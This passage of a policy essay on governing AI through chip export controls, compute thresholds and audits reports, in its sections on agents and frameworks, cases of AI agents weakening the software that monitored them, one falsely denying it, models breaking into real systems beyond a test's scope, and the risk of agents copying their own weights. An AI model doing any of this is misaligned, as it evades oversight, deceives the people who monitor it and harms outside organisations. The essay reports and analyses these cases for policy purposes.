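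The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is weaker than a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). In the earlier example of a country with 20,000 H100s, a forbidden training run took 146 days. A developer with that many chips could have finished at least four such runs between the start of the investigation and the listing.

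Technical reasons only partly explain the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the department paused its investigation after NVIDIA's general counsel contacted the export bureau, then held up the listing for months. The department acted after Huang resigned over leaks about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. NVIDIA reinstated him hours before the listing appeared.

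Governments may still be able to track chips. The United States has never followed them from owner to owner as the IAEA follows reactor fuel, so the smuggling is evidence against the present system rather than against the registers and location checks that researchers have proposed. The small number of suppliers also helps once they have a reason to act. Nanos and colleagues cite reports from the following weeks that NVIDIA told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order.

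### Renting chips from abroad

American law restricted where chips went but not who used them remotely, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping these rentals after Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to them.

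*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) closed much of the gap on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its national caps.

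"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the Diffusion Rule used for its caps, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit covers a single data centre or several operating as one. Otherwise a Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of 20 data centres and connect them. It might still rent the same chips without connecting the data centres, which would let it answer customers' questions but not do one large training run.

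This rule has no close parallel in uranium controls. A power company can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the fuel still has to come home through customs, whereas a developer who rents chips can train a model in Johor and download it in Beijing. The data centre operator therefore has to act as the inspector, finding out who ultimately owns each customer and, because recommendation systems are exempt, what the customer's software does.

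The bureau describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, and it mostly is, but it has gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

### What strict enforcement could change

Rhodium Group estimates how much difference enforcement would make by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under a looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under a stricter one, the United States would enforce its limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute.

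| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The size of the gap in 2030 depends a good deal on both American policy and the speed of Chinese production, which the United States controls only in part. A loose policy combined with slow Chinese production leaves the same gap as a strict policy combined with fast production. Rhodium expects that the government probably won't commit fully to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House keeps changing.

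### How fast a threshold decays

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen by perhaps a third in 80 years. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls much faster. If training becomes more efficient by a constant factor *g* each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Egan's figure of a halving every eight months makes *g* about 2.8. Suppose a government wants to stop anyone from secretly training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows what inspectors would have to look for, assuming a 100-day run at 40% utilisation.

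| Years from now | Training compute for the same ability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 160 |

A cluster of 29,000 chips needs its own substation, while 160 H100s would fit in a few rooms. About 40 of NVIDIA's more powerful Rubin chips could do the same work as those 160, and the company sells more than 40 in a single rack.

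Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the halving time was about eight months but could be from five to 14. After three years, the number of H100s needed would be about 200 with a five-month halving time and 4,900 with a 14-month one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, a small group hiding a few hundred chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

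People often confuse this figure with a much larger one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the price of getting answers from a finished model, and it falls for several reasons besides better training, including cheaper chips and smaller models that imitate larger ones. Using 13 instead of 2.8 in the formula would understate the compute needed after two years by a factor of about 21.

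The fourth premise is therefore false for any fixed level of ability, but it holds for the best models, because the largest training runs keep growing. Controlling chips should remain useful for years if the worry is that a rival will have a better model than everyone else. But the premise fails if the worry is that a model will help an amateur make a pathogen, because the amateur needs only a model that is good enough for that task.

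### What a delay is worth

Most people don't have to wait for training to become cheap, because they can download a model that someone else has trained. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is wider.

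These lags are shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If China has a sixth of America's compute and China's supply doubles every six months, it needs about 15 months to reach America's present level. If its algorithms also improve at Egan's rate, it needs about nine months. Chinese developers may have shortened the lag further by training on the outputs of American models, or by concentrating their chips on a few projects. Benchmarks may also overstate their models' abilities.

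The chip limits may still have some effect. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas NVIDIA chips. A company has little to gain from telling its investors that. Rhodium expects strict enforcement in 2027 to double the compute gap, which by the same arithmetic would set Chinese developers back by between three and a half and six months.

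Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can provide "a window of time" before competitors catch up. One way to use that time is to fix software flaws. Anthropic gave other businesses early access to Mythos so that they could repair the flaws it had found, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Six months is long enough for a big software company to fix many flaws, but it may not be long enough for a hospital that runs old equipment, or for vaccine makers, who took 11 months in 2020 to get from the genome of a new virus to an approved vaccine.

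In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about power in too few hands. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that other people might use to hurt millions. But the comparison can also encourage governments to hurry. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A government that took this advice would use the time it had gained to build the dangerous technology sooner.

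Klyman and Piliero would use the time to negotiate agreements about behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships but agreed on how to act when they sailed close together, and countries might similarly agree to announce dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run. Klyman and Piliero also recall that Americans shared with the Soviets the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and they suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. But a promise to announce training runs is of little use unless somebody can check it, and the most practical way to check is to know where the chips are.

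Nuclear policy, too, has often worked by delaying weapons programmes, as the Iran deal was meant to. In other countries, the delays lasted long enough for governments to change their minds. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival nuclear programmes around 1990, after military rule had ended, and few governments change course that much in six months.

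## One test case for all the metaphors: a model that can be copied and can act

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert. Its trillion weights, at one byte each, take up a terabyte, about as much as a small portable drive holds. The laboratory runs the model as an agent, using software that lets it run programs, send messages, see the results and choose its next step. The agent has accounts on the laboratory's servers and internet access. Somebody could copy the weights, or the agent could do something nobody asked for.

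### What each metaphor would recommend

A government that treated the laboratory as an oil company could make it pay the people whose writing it used for training. That would change who profits from the model, but a thief would still get the same file. A break-up like Standard Oil's could make theft easier, because each successor company would want a complete copy of the model and would have to guard it. A government that treated the model as a national resource might ban its export, as China's draft rules could, but the agent can break into a computer abroad without its weights leaving the country.

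People who see the training data as a commons might want the laboratory to publish the weights, since the public helped make them. Small companies could then use the model to find flaws in their own software, but criminals could use it to find those flaws too. Most of the criminals' victims would have had no say in the decision to publish, and sharing hazardous data has the same problem.

Under utility regulation, the laboratory would have a duty to serve, which would make it harder to turn away a suspicious customer. The laboratory would meter tokens, but ten million tokens cost the same whether the agent uses them to repair a hospital's software or break into it. Electrical safety codes are a better precedent because they would suggest outside tests and a reliable way to shut the agent down.

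Rationing chips would come too late to affect this model's training, but it could slow the laboratory's next model and limit how many copies of this one run at once. Still, four Rubin chips can hold the whole model, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import far more than four without a licence.

The comparison with uranium is the most useful one for preventing theft. The laboratory should keep the weights in a few guarded places, vet everyone who can reach them and never let one person move them alone. Nuclear accounting would not help, because nothing goes missing when somebody makes a copy. Nuclear guards also watch for outsiders and disloyal staff, not for the material itself trying to escape, as a model that can act might.

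### Passive, measured and held

All five comparisons assume that the thing being governed is passive, that its quantity shows how much it matters, and that whoever holds it controls it. These assumptions are roughly true of chips. A chip does nothing until someone runs a program on it, 50,000 chips can do far more than 50, and the owner can switch them off.

It is much less true of weights. Fifty copies of a model are no more skilled than one, and anyone with one copy can make more, so an inspector who destroyed 49 of 50 stolen copies would achieve very little. With agents, even holding the only copy may not be enough, because a laboratory can own the chips, pay for the electricity and keep the weights secret without knowing what its agent will do next.

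Cattle and microbes are closer comparisons for a model that can act and be copied. Farmers have long had to pay for crops that their cattle trample, so the law can deal with property that moves by itself. Dangerous microbes multiply, and laboratories contain them instead of counting them. But an agent with access to the company's files can sometimes read the rules meant to contain it, which cattle and microbes cannot do.

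### Stealing or publishing the weights

At ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A server limited to one megabyte a second can still send about 250,000 tokens of answers every second, but copying the weights would take more than 11 days, in which time the security team might notice. A limit on quantity does work here, because a model is much larger than the text it produces.

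A limit on transfer speed does not stop someone from carrying a model's weights out of the building on a drive. In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo described 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware before delivery. The team thought companies could not yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The agent itself might also copy the weights. An agent that writes code for the laboratory has much of an employee's access. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the risks from such agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot focused on "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission.

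A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, and the laboratory might never find out. Publishing the weights gives everyone a copy, including the people who defend banks and hospitals. But anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The laboratory also cannot withdraw a published model after discovering a problem, whereas engineers can change a model overnight if it runs only on the laboratory's own servers.

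### Agents that went beyond their instructions

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. The four newest involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Later that month, ABC News reported two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

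*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the models could reach the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a set of records containing the fourth, so the company searched a broader set of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

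A model that believes it is in a simulation may not be trying to harm anyone. Anthropic at first took roughly this view in a letter to Congress, where it blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals". It treated the incidents much like a chemical leak, in which the fault lies with whoever left the valve open. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later retreated from that position.

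A misconfigured network was not to blame in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately turned on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is not a guide to ordinary use, because the task was hacking and Anthropic's usual safeguards against it were off.

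Controls on chips or data would hardly have affected any of these cases. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write a million tokens, which is a fifty-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The agents ran on chips that their developers or testers were entitled to use, and the damage was done through ordinary internet connections. Cutting those connections would have prevented the damage, so containment remains useful. But it also limits what an agent can do, because people want agents for tasks that need internet access, such as booking flights and fixing websites.

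### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models need special rules. Neither owns the compute, shares it out or limits how much anyone may use. A health service that invites everyone over 50 for cancer screening uses age in the same way, as an easily checked sign of who is more likely to need attention.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. SB 53, the California law that revived CalCompute, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that train such models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

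| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the authorities or the public | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce systemic risks | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including from models it uses internally |
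| Security | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Explain how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation |

The main criticism is that compute is a poor guide to danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek built the model that surprised American companies in early 2025 on one with 37 billion active parameters, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, that training took

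6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Training compute also leaves out the extra computing that a model does while answering, and any fixed threshold decays as algorithms improve.

The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, defend a threshold only as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Once the model exists, regulators can use tests to decide what precautions it needs. The EU comes close to this design, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. California's law doesn't let regulators designate models this way, though a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

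In the case of the laboratory with the skilled hacking model, both laws address security and the model's behaviour, which the resource metaphors do not. But California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. The company has to report a theft of weights or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. It has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter and calls for companies to report within five days if somebody steals the weights or the model copies itself out.

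### Frameworks and outside reviews

Both laws rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. A company's safety framework says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what precautions it will take if it finds them, and the company can rewrite it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility.

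Companies don't always apply the precautions they announce, either. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic contractors' conversations for 11 months. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026.

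Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. It says the models probably don't have strong abilities that they can hide, severe misalignment would probably have come to light, and safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

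METR's researchers checked this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

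If they are right, the low rating would not apply to a more capable model like the one in the thought experiment. The review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

METR had much better access for its next project, which measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

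An outside reviewer that learns more may be able to publish less. The IAEA, which sees commercial secrets in nuclear plants, keeps the details confidential and reports its conclusions to its member states. An AI auditor could give the full evidence to a government, if the government had people able to assess it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, explains that an American order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days' government access to certain models before developers release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

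### Self-policing under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the results. The companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord therefore deals directly with what agents do, which none of the resource metaphors does.

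It originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then.

On this timetable, the auditors could arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. The standards are also internal to each company, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules that apply to every company, so that investors can compare the results. If each AI developer writes its own standards, passing an audit may mean little more than that the company did what it had planned. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no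 deadline for finishing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that its steps might one day become law. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, two of the three biggest cloud companies.

The record of incident reporting suggests that voluntary promises can be trusted only in part. OpenAI's September disclosures were the first under a new framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). But earlier that month, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes its response). Still, without voluntary reporting, hardly anyone outside the companies would know about most of the 19 cases.

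### What control of chips can still do

Chip controls can affect developers who refuse to sign an accord and projects that escape audits because nobody knows about them. They also work before a dangerous model exists, when a government can still prevent or delay the training run.

They don't require anyone to understand the model either. A customs officer can count chips without knowing whether a model is honest, but METR's specialists could not confidently rule out misalignment even after reading Anthropic's internal report. If researchers cannot yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a limit on the number of very large training runs may be among the few precautions that do not depend on their judgement. Such a limit is crude because it would also delay models that might have been safe and useful.

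Once the model exists, chips still determine how widely anyone can use it. A thief with 40 Rubin chips could hold ten copies of the trillion-parameter model, while the laboratory, with 40,000 chips, could hold 10,000. Ten copies may be enough to break into a bank, but not to attack thousands of companies at once.

An agent that escapes also needs chips to run on. The laboratory's staff can shut down its own machines, but if the agent has copied itself to rented machines elsewhere, they have to find those first. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities might notice an account that no person had opened.
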